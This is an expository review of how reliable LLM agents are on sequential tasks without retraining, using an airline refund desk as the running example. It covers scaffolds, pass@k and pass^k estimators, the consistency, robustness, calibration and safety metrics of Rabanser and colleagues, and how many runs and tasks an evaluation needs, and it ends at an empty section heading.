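# Evaluating the reliability of general-purpose language models for sequential decisions without retraining

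## What it means to rely on a model that has not been retrained

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training on a huge body of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words it is likely to produce next. A general-purpose model is not built for any single job. The same model can draft a letter, repair a program or answer a customer, depending on the text it receives. Companies and researchers now also give these models tasks with many steps, in which the model looks something up, acts on what it finds and then acts again. Many of them write instructions for the model and connect it to software without retraining it. A model that handled a task correctly yesterday may not do so today, and the people who depend on it usually cannot change its weights to correct it.

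### A task made of steps

In a sequential decision task, each action changes the situation in which later actions are chosen. For example, a customer writes to an airline's refund desk that the airline has cancelled her flight, and she wants a refund and compensation. Whoever handles the request must check her identity, read the policy, compute the sum and issue the payment.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that simulates customer service, includes a policy of this kind. A customer can cancel a booking if they made it within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the ticket is business class. Otherwise, they need travel insurance and a reason it covers. If the passenger has already flown any part of the trip, the case goes to a human. A customer who complains about a cancelled flight and asks for compensation may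 also receive a certificate worth $100 per passenger, but only if they have silver or gold membership, travel insurance or a business class ticket. So if the airline cancels a flight, a gold member travelling with two companions can get a refund and a $300 certificate, while an uninsured regular member in economy can get only the refund.

In the notation of *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026), the agent at step t receives an observation Xₜ, takes an action aₜ and then earns a reward rₜ. Its history is Hₜ = (X₁, a₁, r₁, …, Xₜ). A policy here is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action, given the history. The best policy maximises the expected total reward E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹rₜ], where γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

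At the refund desk, the state is the airline's database together with what the customer wants. The agent never sees all of it. Its observations are the records it looks up and the messages the customer sends, and its actions are database operations and replies. τ-bench gives no partial credit. An agent passes only if the final database matches the one correct result and its replies contained the required information. Software checks both, which is quick and objective but a little lenient, because an agent that breaks the policy by canceling a booking before the customer agrees can still pass.

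The sequence of actions matters in such tasks because one action can rule out another. In the retail part of τ-bench, an agent can exchange items from an order only once. When a customer wanted to exchange two items, an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, exchanged only the first. The call was valid, but it made the second exchange impossible.

### Steering a model through its context

In-context use means steering a model only through the text it receives. For the refund agent, that text includes instructions (the airline's policy), perhaps some worked examples (transcripts of refunds that an employee handled well), the conversation history, and feedback, such as an error message when a payment method does not exist. Handling refunds does not change the model's weights, so nothing about a mistake the agent makes on Monday carries over to Tuesday's customers unless somebody adds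 it to the text.

The text a model is given can greatly affect its performance. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline policy from the instructions, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The weaker GPT-3.5 fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, probably because it had made little use of the policy. These models are old, and the exact percentages deserve little weight because later checking found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. On the 26 sound tasks, they found that recent models break the rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation.

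Retraining changes a model's weights. In fine-tuning, a developer collects examples of good work and adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to produce similar work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Every commercial model has already been through a good deal of both, so "not retrained" here means not retrained by the user. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) add in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that developers now train models together with particular agent software, so a model may be better prepared to work with one piece of agent software than with another.

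Many users cannot retrain the model they rely on. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned an OpenAI model lost the option on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers will lose it on January 6, 2027. Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through its own developer interface, though customers could fine-tune one small, now old model through Amazon's cloud, as Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) describes. Anyone with the data, hardware and staff can still retrain models with downloadable weights.

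OpenAI's stated reason was that newer models follow instructions so well that few customers still need fine-tuning. Its email to developers, quoted by the software company Tessl, said that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". That may be right for many uses, but there is evidence that models do worse on long tasks without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues gave an openly available model a few demonstrations of optimal play in artificial decision problems and then let it act, with and without fine-tuning beforehand. In the longer problems, fine-tuning roughly halved the gap between the model's result and the best possible one. Their mathematical analysis of a much simplified model suggests that adding examples to the prompt reduces only part of the error, and that reducing another part requires more training. The experiment depended on knowing the optimal action at every step,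 which a refund desk rarely does, and it did not test whether a stronger model without fine-tuning would have done better still.

Users of hosted models also give up control over how long their model stays available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for preview versions. It will remove the original August 2025 version of GPT-5 from its service on December 11, 2026. An airline that spent months testing how far it could trust that model has to test the replacement from scratch.

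### The agent loop and the scaffold

A call to a model produces one piece of text. To issue a refund, a program has to call the model repeatedly and carry out the actions it outputs. An agent is a model in this kind of loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one version in detail. Software first sets up the instructions and the list of available tools. It then assembles the context and sends it to the model, which returns either a request to use a tool or a final answer. If the request is for the customer's booking, the software fetches the record from the database, which the model never accesses directly, and adds it to the context. The software shortens the context if it has grown too long, then calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

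The common form of this loop comes from *ReAct* by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), which lets the model write "thoughts" between its actions. A thought such as "the airline cancelled this flight, so insurance is irrelevant" changes nothing outside the model, but it joins the context and can guide the next step. With one or two examples in the prompt and no retraining, the method beat systems trained on thousands of tasks or more, by 34 percentage points in a text game and 10 on a simulated shopping site. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the gains to prompt examples that closely resembled the test tasks, rather than to the thoughts, and found that trivial changes to those examples, such as synonyms, hurt performance. Still, most agents today reason, call a tool and read the result, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in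 *Finding the Right Fit*.

A model's scaffold is everything around it that makes it an agent. Many recent papers say "harness" instead, and some use the two words for different stages of the same software, a distinction that Gertler and colleagues found hard to maintain in practice. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Lists of a scaffold's parts vary in length, but the following recur.

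The system prompt is the text that the model reads first. For the refund agent, it holds the policy, guidance on the tools, and the current date and time, which the agent needs to apply the 24-hour rule. The model can break a rule that appears only in the prompt, so code must enforce any mandatory rule. τ-bench enforces some rules in code and states others only in the prompt. Its software rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but it will cancel any booking the agent names, even an ineligible one.

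Tools are functions that the model can call by name. Some only read data, like a booking search, and others change it, like a cancellation. A scaffold can attach permissions to tools, so that searches run automatically but payments need an employee's approval. Even the wording of a tool's description can affect what the model can do with it.

Context management determines what the model sees at each step. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is its working memory, and every lookup and reply takes up some of it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the purpose of the entire scaffold as supplying everything useful for the next step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. This is hard to do. For example, if the software summarises a long conversation and omits the fact that the customer has already flown the outbound leg, the model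 wrongly issues a refund instead of passing the case to a human.

Planning splits the task into parts and orders them, so that the agent checks eligibility before it promises anything. Some scaffolds store the plan outside the conversation so that shortening the context cannot damage it.

Retries repeat a step that failed for a temporary reason, such as a slow connection. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) also mentions switching to a different model when retrying does not help. Retrying a search is harmless, but retrying a payment could mean paying twice, because the first request may have gone through and only the confirmation got lost.

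Checks test whether the agent has done the work, instead of relying on the model's report that it has. The scaffold might compare the refund with the original fare before releasing it. It can also handle a sensitive step without the model, such as multiplying $100 by the number of passengers. If a check is too lenient, it provides reassurance but catches few errors.

A stopping rule ends a run when the model marks the task as finished, the run reaches a limit set by the scaffold (30 actions in τ-bench), or the case passes to a human. Limits are necessary because agents can get stuck. ReAct (2022) describes a model repeating the same thoughts and actions without breaking out of the loop.

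### Capability and reliability

Suppose that the refund agent handles nine requests in ten correctly. Rabanser and colleagues point out that such an agent may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. As an assistant, it drafts a decision, and an employee reads it before any money moves. A wrong draft wastes a few minutes if the employee notices the error. If the same agent handles a thousand requests a day unattended, it makes about a hundred wrong decisions a day, and the customer is the first to notice them, if anyone does.

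A success rate of nine in ten measures capability, which is what a model can do at least sometimes, or on average. Reliability concerns how consistently the model succeeds across repeated attempts and changed conditions, how well people can predict its failures, and how much harm those failures cause. The average success rate, known as pass@1, is not enough to determine much of this, including pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed.

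Two agents with the same average success rate can fail in very different ways. One airline agent might always mishandle bookings with several payment methods, which make up a tenth of all requests, and get everything else right. Another might fail on a random tenth of attempts at any request. The airline can send the first agent's difficult cases to an employee and trust it with the rest, but it can't tell in advance which requests the second agent will get wrong. The second agent will also treat customers with identical requests differently. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent could create legal liability if it approves the same refund on three attempts and denies it on two.

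Reliability requires more than repeatability. A reliable refund agent also makes the same decision when the customer phrases the request differently or the database returns its fields in a different order. It reports less confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong, and its mistakes tend to be ones that can be corrected. For example, an airline can reverse the refusal of a valid claim much more easily than it can recover a payment to an impostor.

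A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so one could object that reliability problems will disappear as models become more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. The objection also has some force for nearly perfect agents, because an agent that fails once in ten thousand attempts can't be very inconsistent. But a low failure rate doesn't show how severe the one failure is, and how close current agents come to such a rate still needs to be measured.

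### Two questions and the evidence on them

An airline that wants an agent to run its refund desk needs to know whether it can rely on the model for this work and whether a different scaffold would make the agent more dependable. The answers may depend on each other. Li and colleagues found that the better of two models in one scaffold can be the worse in another.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Probability theory describes how small errors add up over many steps, under assumptions that real agents may violate. Controlled experiments give a model artificial choices with a known best action, which makes mistakes easy to identify, but these choices are very different from those at a refund desk. Repeated benchmark runs use more realistic tasks and show how much results vary between attempts. Researchers isolate the effect of a scaffold by holding the model fixed and changing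 the software around it. Records of deployed agents come closest to what the airline wants to know, but nobody controls which tasks those agents receive, and many of their failures may go unnoticed.

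## The measures of reliability

Suppose the airline tests its refund agent on a hundred typical requests and runs each one several times. The results form a grid of passes and failures, with a row for each request and a column for each run. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the grid's average, called pass@1, and often estimate it from a single run per task. Other measures also reflect how the failures are spread across the requests.

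### Success over repeated runs

Let p be the chance that one run at a given task succeeds. If k runs are independent of each other, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. A benchmark's score on each measure is the average over its tasks. When k is 1, both measures equal pass@1.

Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k in 2021 to evaluate Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, as Jiang, Zheng and colleagues recount in *Beyond Pass@k* (2026). Generating ten versions of a short function takes little compute, and automatic tests can pick out one that works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k in the τ-bench paper in 2024 for work such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right every time.

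Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks repeatedly. An all-or-nothing agent always solves eight of them and never solves the other two, while an erratic agent solves each task 80% of the time.

| | All-or-nothing agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

Extra attempts don't change the all-or-nothing agent's result. The erratic agent fails five times in a row with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, and succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a program can recognise a correct result, the erratic agent is the better choice, because the program can rerun it until a result passes. At a refund desk, where nobody knows the right answer in advance, the all-or-nothing agent is preferable.

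Both pass^k and pass@k have to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Raising the average success rate to the power k gives the correct pass^k only if every task has the same p, as with the erratic agent. When p differs between tasks, the average of pᵏ is higher than the kth power of the average, so this shortcut underestimates pass^k. For the all-or-nothing agent, it gives a pass^5 of 33% when the true value is 80%. Calculating pass@k from the average success rate leads to an overestimate instead, giving the same agent a pass@5 of 99.97% when the true value is still 80%.

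Real agents fall between these extremes. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on each of a set of desktop computer tasks. The model succeeded in 70.2% of runs and solved 61.2% of tasks all three times. If each run had independently had a 70.2% chance of success on every task, the expected share of tasks solved all three times would have been 34.6%.

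Unlike pass^k, the average success rate raised to the power k gives the chance that k customers with randomly drawn requests all get the right result. For five customers, each with a request drawn from the ten, that chance is 33% with either agent. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulation, interprets pass^8 as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but that holds only if all eight bring the same request. An airline needs pass^k if it is concerned about treating identical customers differently, and the average if it wants to know how often a whole morning goes smoothly.

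On a software engineering blog, Brooker (2026) objects that pass@k is "exponentially forgiving", since a fairly small k can make almost any agent look good, while users are unhappy with an agent that works once in ten tries. Brooker accepts the measure for simple tasks with a reliable automatic check and no person waiting for the result. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, adopts pass^k because plant operators cannot keep retrying, but by default it reports the value at k = 1, which is just the average success rate.

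### Estimating pass@k and pass^k from a few runs

Nobody knows p. A tester knows only that an agent succeeded in c of n runs. Yao and colleagues give these estimates for one task, to average over all tasks:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and it is zero if n is less than k. The pass^k estimate is therefore the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, there are 252 groups of five, and 56 contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Every group of five contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%.

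Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that their average over many repetitions of the whole experiment would equal the true value. The simpler formula (c/n)ᵏ is biased, although Schmid presents it as the definition in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that it in effect draws runs with replacement, so one success can count several times. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 80%, its true pass^5 is about 33%, but the simpler formula averages about 41% over repeated ten-run experiments.

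An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single experiment, especially when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The formula estimates its pass^8 at 2.2%, but if its true success rate were 80%, pass^8 would be 16.8%. With ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 for one task can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. Averaging over many tasks reduces the error, but the estimate for any one task is very imprecise.

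The formulas also require every run to repeat the same task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) specifies that no attempt may change the outside world for later ones. If the refund agent cancels a booking in its first run and nobody restores the database, its second run is a different task. Jiang and colleagues describe a cruder mistake, in which the evaluation software counts each unit test of a single program as a separate run. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 98%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although neither program works.

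Testers must also decide what counts as a failure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 20 runs for each of its 507 tasks, counts system errors as failed runs. This matches the customer's experience but counts outages against the agent. None of these rates includes cost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines cost per success as the total cost of all runs, including failed attempts, recovery and human review, divided by the number of successes. An agent that succeeds on the third try can therefore cost more than its price per run suggests.

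### Consistency

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or that it is bad at the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues designed twelve metrics to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Each ranges from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and belongs to one of four groups that recur in the safety standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four of the metrics concern consistency, the degree to which an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by running each task five times.

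Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs at the task that succeeded. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, for a coin flip. The formula is 1 minus the ratio of the observed variance to that maximum. The all-or-nothing agent scores 1, and the erratic agent, at 80% on every task, has a true value of 0.36.

An agent that always fails also scores 1 on outcome consistency, because its results are perfectly repeatable, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that this effect appears in their own results, where some models are more consistent on harder tasks. The metric also partly depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on average must have a true outcome consistency of at least 0.81, however its failures are distributed.

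Five runs also overstate the reliability of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run has a true score of 0, but five runs cannot split evenly, so its lowest possible score on a task is 0.04. Occasionally all five runs agree by chance and the task scores 1, and the agent's average score is 0.2. In general, for an agent with success probability p, the expected excess with K runs is 4p(1 − p)/K, which shrinks as K increases and is zero for agents that always succeed or always fail.

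Comparing the runs in pairs removes this bias. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, define consistency as the average similarity between all pairs of an agent's outputs, which is an unbiased estimate at any sample size. When each output is either a pass or a failure, this average is the share of pairs that agree. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives an estimate on the same scale as outcome consistency, and this estimate averages 0 for the coin-flip agent, which is the correct value.

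Anyone comparing published scores should check which formula produced them. Rabanser and colleagues thank several readers for finding a mistake in an earlier version of outcome consistency. Princeton's *Methodology* page, accompanying the group's online results, gives a formula that divides the variance by p̂(1 − p̂) instead of 0.25. If the numerator is the sample variance, the score is 0 for every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeds four times in five gets the same consistency score as one that succeeds twice in five.

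Two further metrics compare trajectories. Distributional consistency is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs, which measures how much the runs differ in the proportion of each action. Sequence consistency is 1 minus the average normalized edit distance between pairs of runs. The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other, and it is normalized by dividing by the length of the longer list. Suppose the refund agent verifies the customer's identity, finds the booking, reads the fare rules and issues the refund. In another run, it reads the fare rules before it finds the booking. The proportions are identical, so distributional consistency is 1. The edit distance is 2 and each list has 4 actions, so sequence consistency is 0.5.

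That change of order is harmless. If the agent had found the booking before it verified the customer's identity, sequence consistency would again be 0.5, but the agent might have shown a stranger someone else's travel plans. So the metric detects variation without showing whether it matters. In audited work, variation is a fault in itself, because an auditor has to follow and approve each path. In open-ended work it may be useful, since an agent that can try several routes is less likely to get stuck. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving the trajectory metrics out of the score there. Raj and colleagues propose giving more weight to differences late in a run, because they consider some early exploration normal. At a refund desk, that would give too little weight to differences in the identity check, which comes first.

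Resource consistency measures how steady an agent's cost, running time and number of calls are across runs. For each resource, a tester divides the standard deviation by the mean. The score is e raised to minus the average of these ratios, so an agent with an average ratio of 0.5 scores 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. This variation makes the agent hard to budget for, even if its answers are good.

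### Robustness

Each of the three robustness metrics is the agent's accuracy under some disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.

To measure prompt robustness, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite every instruction in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, without changing the task. For environment robustness, they renamed data fields, switched 24-hour times to 12-hour ones and wrapped the database's replies in an extra layer of formatting. For fault robustness, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or server error.

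The fault test is milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. An error reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, or in about 2% of calls, so a high score is weak evidence that the agent itself handles faults well.

The ratio has two problems of its own. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 72% gives the same score, 0.8, as a fall from 20% to 16%, although the airline loses far more customers in the first case. Gains can also cancel losses. If an agent normally solves tasks 1 to 8 out of ten, and solves tasks 3 to 10 after rewording, its robustness is 1 even though the wording changed the result on four tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues avoid this cancellation by comparing results task by task. They count the tasks that an agent solved every time before but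 not under the new conditions, and separately count those that it solves every time only under the new conditions.

### Predictability

The three predictability metrics test whether an agent's stated confidence is a useful guide to its results. After each run, Rabanser and colleagues show the agent its full history and ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Alternatives such as training a separate model to predict failures or reading probabilities from inside the model need labelled data or access that most customers of commercial models lack.

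Calibration compares confidence with success rates. The tester sorts the results into bins by stated confidence, ten of equal width in the Princeton methodology, and computes the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of results in bin b and N is the total. The calibration score is 1 − ECE. If a refund agent claims 90% confidence on a group of cases and is right on only 55% of them, that group has an error of 35 points. An airline that pays out automatically above 85% would be making many wrong payments.

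Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. It is calculated by pairing every success with every failure and finding the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. This share is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and random guessing gives 0.5. The Princeton methodology counts a tie as half, but the formula in the paper counts it as zero. The difference matters for agents that keep reporting the same round number. An agent that always reports 80% gets 0.5 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

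The Brier score combines the two qualities. With confidence c between 0 and 1, and outcome y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

1 − average of (c − y)²

Suppose the erratic agent always reports 80%. Its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.84, but its confidence doesn't help the airline choose which cases to check. Another agent might report 60% whenever it is right and 55% whenever it is wrong. This agent is badly calibrated, but its discrimination is perfect, so the airline could catch every mistake by sending all cases below 58% to an employee.

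A Brier score can make an agent's confidence reports look more informative than they are. An agent that reports 50% every time scores 0.75 whatever happens, so most of the scale lies below what an agent can get without knowing whether it succeeded. High accuracy also raises the score. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time and always reports 99% scores 0.99 without identifying any failures. Because the agent reports its confidence only after the run, the report can prevent a wrong refund only if the scaffold holds the payment until then.

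### Safety and the overall score

The two safety metrics separate how often an agent breaks the rules from how much harm it does when it breaks them. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity starts from the tasks that do have one. The worst violation in each gets a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if it is medium and 1 if it is high, and the score is 1 minus the average weight. The combined safety score is

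1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity weight of those tasks)

GPT-4o acts as the judge. It checks the record of each run for violations such as charging the wrong amount, cancelling a booking without the customer's consent or skipping the identity check. This can reveal violations that don't show in the final database. If the agent skips the identity check and the caller happens to be the real customer, the database is correct, but an impostor could have got through too. The judge can be wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues list among the limits of their work.

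The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the violations that matter most are rare, and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 overall and causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety as a fourth, equally weighted part would raise its overall score to about 0.85. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

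The argument also applies within the safety score, which is an average too. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks gets 0.99, the same as the one that causes a catastrophe in 1%, because a severe violation has only four times the weight of a minor one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the harm from agents as heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. No fixed set of three weights can represent that well. The airline would learn more from a list of the severe violations than from the score.

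The weights behind the overall score are also a choice, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. The Brier score is the only measure of predictability in the total, so it makes up a third of it, while outcome consistency makes up a ninth. An agent with 0.6 for consistency, 0.9 for predictability and 0.9 for robustness would average 0.8, and so would one with 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. If the airline cared twice as much about consistency as about each of the other two, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.83. A single number is convenient for following progress across many models, but a buyer should look at the separate scores for consistency, predictability and robustness.

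The twelve metrics leave out some qualities. For agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability and governability. Roughly, these are whether people can repair what an agent has done and whether they can keep it under control. The refund agent could do well on all twelve metrics and still leave no usable record of which bookings it changed.

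### From a measure to a requirement

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet fit agents in general, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet or how much its environment may change. The definition is easier to apply to a single narrow use, such as an airline's refund desk. The airline can define a wrong refund, take test cases from last year's requests and repeat the tests whenever the model or the scaffold changes.

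The airline also has to decide how often it can tolerate each kind of failure, which it cannot do with a single target for the success rate. Aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours but allow minor faults far more often. At a thousand requests a day, the airline might accept ten clumsy but harmless replies a day, a rate of 1%, but only one payment to an impostor a year, a rate of one in 365,000.

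Whether an error can be reversed can matter as much as the size of the loss. The airline can reverse a wrongly refused claim, but not a payment to an impostor once it has gone out. Holding each payment for a day lets the airline reverse some errors that would otherwise be permanent. Because actions differ in both the size of the possible loss and whether it can be reversed, reliability requirements should be set for each action rather than for the agent as a whole.

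An agent can be less reliable if a person reviews its results. If an employee catches nine out of ten wrong payments, the agent can make ten times as many for the same final harm, so an error rate of one in 36,500 would be enough. This calculation depends on the employee staying attentive, but someone who has approved hundreds of correct refunds in a row may stop reading them carefully, and Rabanser and colleagues note that fluent text can make people trust an agent too much. Reviewing only the doubtful cases takes less work, but it requires good discrimination, because nobody would review the mistakes the agent made confidently.

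Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work. In Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on draft guidance from the US standards agency, the same group offers its framework as a way for evaluators to measure more than accuracy. They also warn that developers can tune an agent to a metric without fixing the underlying fault, and say that passing a threshold should be necessary for deployment but never sufficient. A threshold may not be practical for the rarest and worst failures, because a few hundred test runs cannot establish a rate of one in 365,000. The airline would do better to have its software block any payment to an account that does not belong to the customer.

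## How many runs and tasks a reliability claim needs

Suppose the airline runs its refund agent once on each of 50 requests and it gets 18 right, a score of 36%. Tomorrow the same agent might get 15 or 21 of those requests right, because its runs vary. The score would also change with 50 other requests, since some requests are harder than others. Repeating the same 50 requests reduces the uncertainty from varying runs, but the airline needs more requests to reduce the uncertainty from which ones it happened to test.

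### Chance within a task and differences between tasks

Milletarì and Kundu treat the tasks in a test as a random sample of all the tasks an agent could face. Each task has its own chance of success, p. If a test has M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(between-task variance + average within-task variance) / M

The between-task variance measures how much p differs from task to task. The within-task variance is p(1 − p)/N for each task, so it shrinks as the number of runs, N, grows. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured score tends to be from the agent's true average.

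Their example is a population of two tasks, which could stand for two kinds of refund request. Three quarters of requests are hard, and the agent succeeds on 20% of those and 80% of the easy ones, so its true average success rate is 35%. The between-task variance is 0.75 × (0.2 − 0.35)² + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.35)² = 0.0675, and the variance of a single run is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for either kind of request.

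| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 requests, 1 run each | 50 | 6.7 points |
| 50 requests, 10 runs each | 500 | 4.1 points |
| 50 requests, unlimited runs | unlimited | 3.7 points |
| 500 requests, 1 run each | 500 | 2.1 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a single run of 50 requests could easily give anything from 22% to 48%. Running each request ten times reduces the standard error, but further runs of the same 50 requests can't bring it below 3.7 points. Running 500 different requests once each takes the same number of runs and nearly halves the standard error compared with ten runs of each of the 50.

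For a fixed number of runs, the average is most precise when each run uses a different task. That design can't measure consistency, though, because estimating pass^5 requires at least five runs per task. In this population, pass^5 is 8.2%. With 50 requests, the standard error of the estimate is 3.9 percentage points with five runs per request, 2.9 with ten and 2.0 with unlimited runs. Even with unlimited runs, the error is about a quarter of the value the airline is trying to measure.

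Testers sometimes count every run as a separate piece of evidence, which makes a score look much more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3.

Different tasks may not be independent either. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that tasks in the same application share menus and navigation, so an agent's results on them tend to be correlated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its first reported interval was too narrow because it treated 370 tasks from only 46 code repositories as independent. If results within a repository had a correlation of 0.2, those 370 tasks would carry about as much information as 154 independent ones. An airline would have the same problem if it wrote 370 test requests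 by rewording 46 old ones.

When a reliability claim covers only the tasks in the test, between-task variance doesn't add to its error, and more runs can make the error as small as the tester likes. Testers can then find out whether a new prompt does better on the same 50 requests, but they can't predict how the agent will handle next month's customers.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how chance affects results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. In each task, the agent must change a project's code to resolve a real issue, such as a bug report, from the code-sharing site GitHub. Automated tests check whether it has succeeded.

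The experiment combined three models with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. The gap between the best and worst scores in ten identical evaluations ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the combinations.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In theory the model then always picks the most likely token, but rounding and the way servers group requests can still change the calculation slightly. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the model then planned to search for a particular piece of code, searched a single file, and later put its change in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the project's source code, searched a whole directory, and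 solved the task.

The variation determines how many evaluations a comparison needs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score between identical evaluations and δ the true difference between two agents. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

evaluations of the whole benchmark. The median σ in the experiment was 1.5 points, so detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 evaluations per agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. For two agents and 500 tasks, the second comparison requires 36,000 runs. With the lowest σ that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, 0.7 points, 8 evaluations per agent would be enough to detect a 1-point gain, but with the highest, 1.8 points, it would take 51.

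These numbers cover only the effect of chance on a fixed set of tasks. If the 500 tasks are a sample of software issues in general, the differences between them add a further standard error. For one of the agents, which averaged 34.4% with a σ of 1.5 points, those two figures imply an added standard error of about 1.5 points. Rerunning the same tasks cannot reduce this error.

The models in the experiment were much weaker than today's best, and stronger models may need fewer runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose the causes of software failures. With the weaker of two models, Luna, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three identical passes, while another scored between 66% and 71%, so a single pass of each could have put either one ahead. The share of cases that an agent solved in some passes but not all was 32% to 36% with Luna, but only 7% to 8% with the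 stronger model, Sol. A tester should therefore estimate σ from a few trial evaluations of the agent being tested instead of borrowing it from another experiment.

The average score can also be steady across runs while results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) evaluated a mid-range model five times, and the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. Yet of the 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 had mixed results, so an engineer should look at those 16 first.

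### Telling two agents apart

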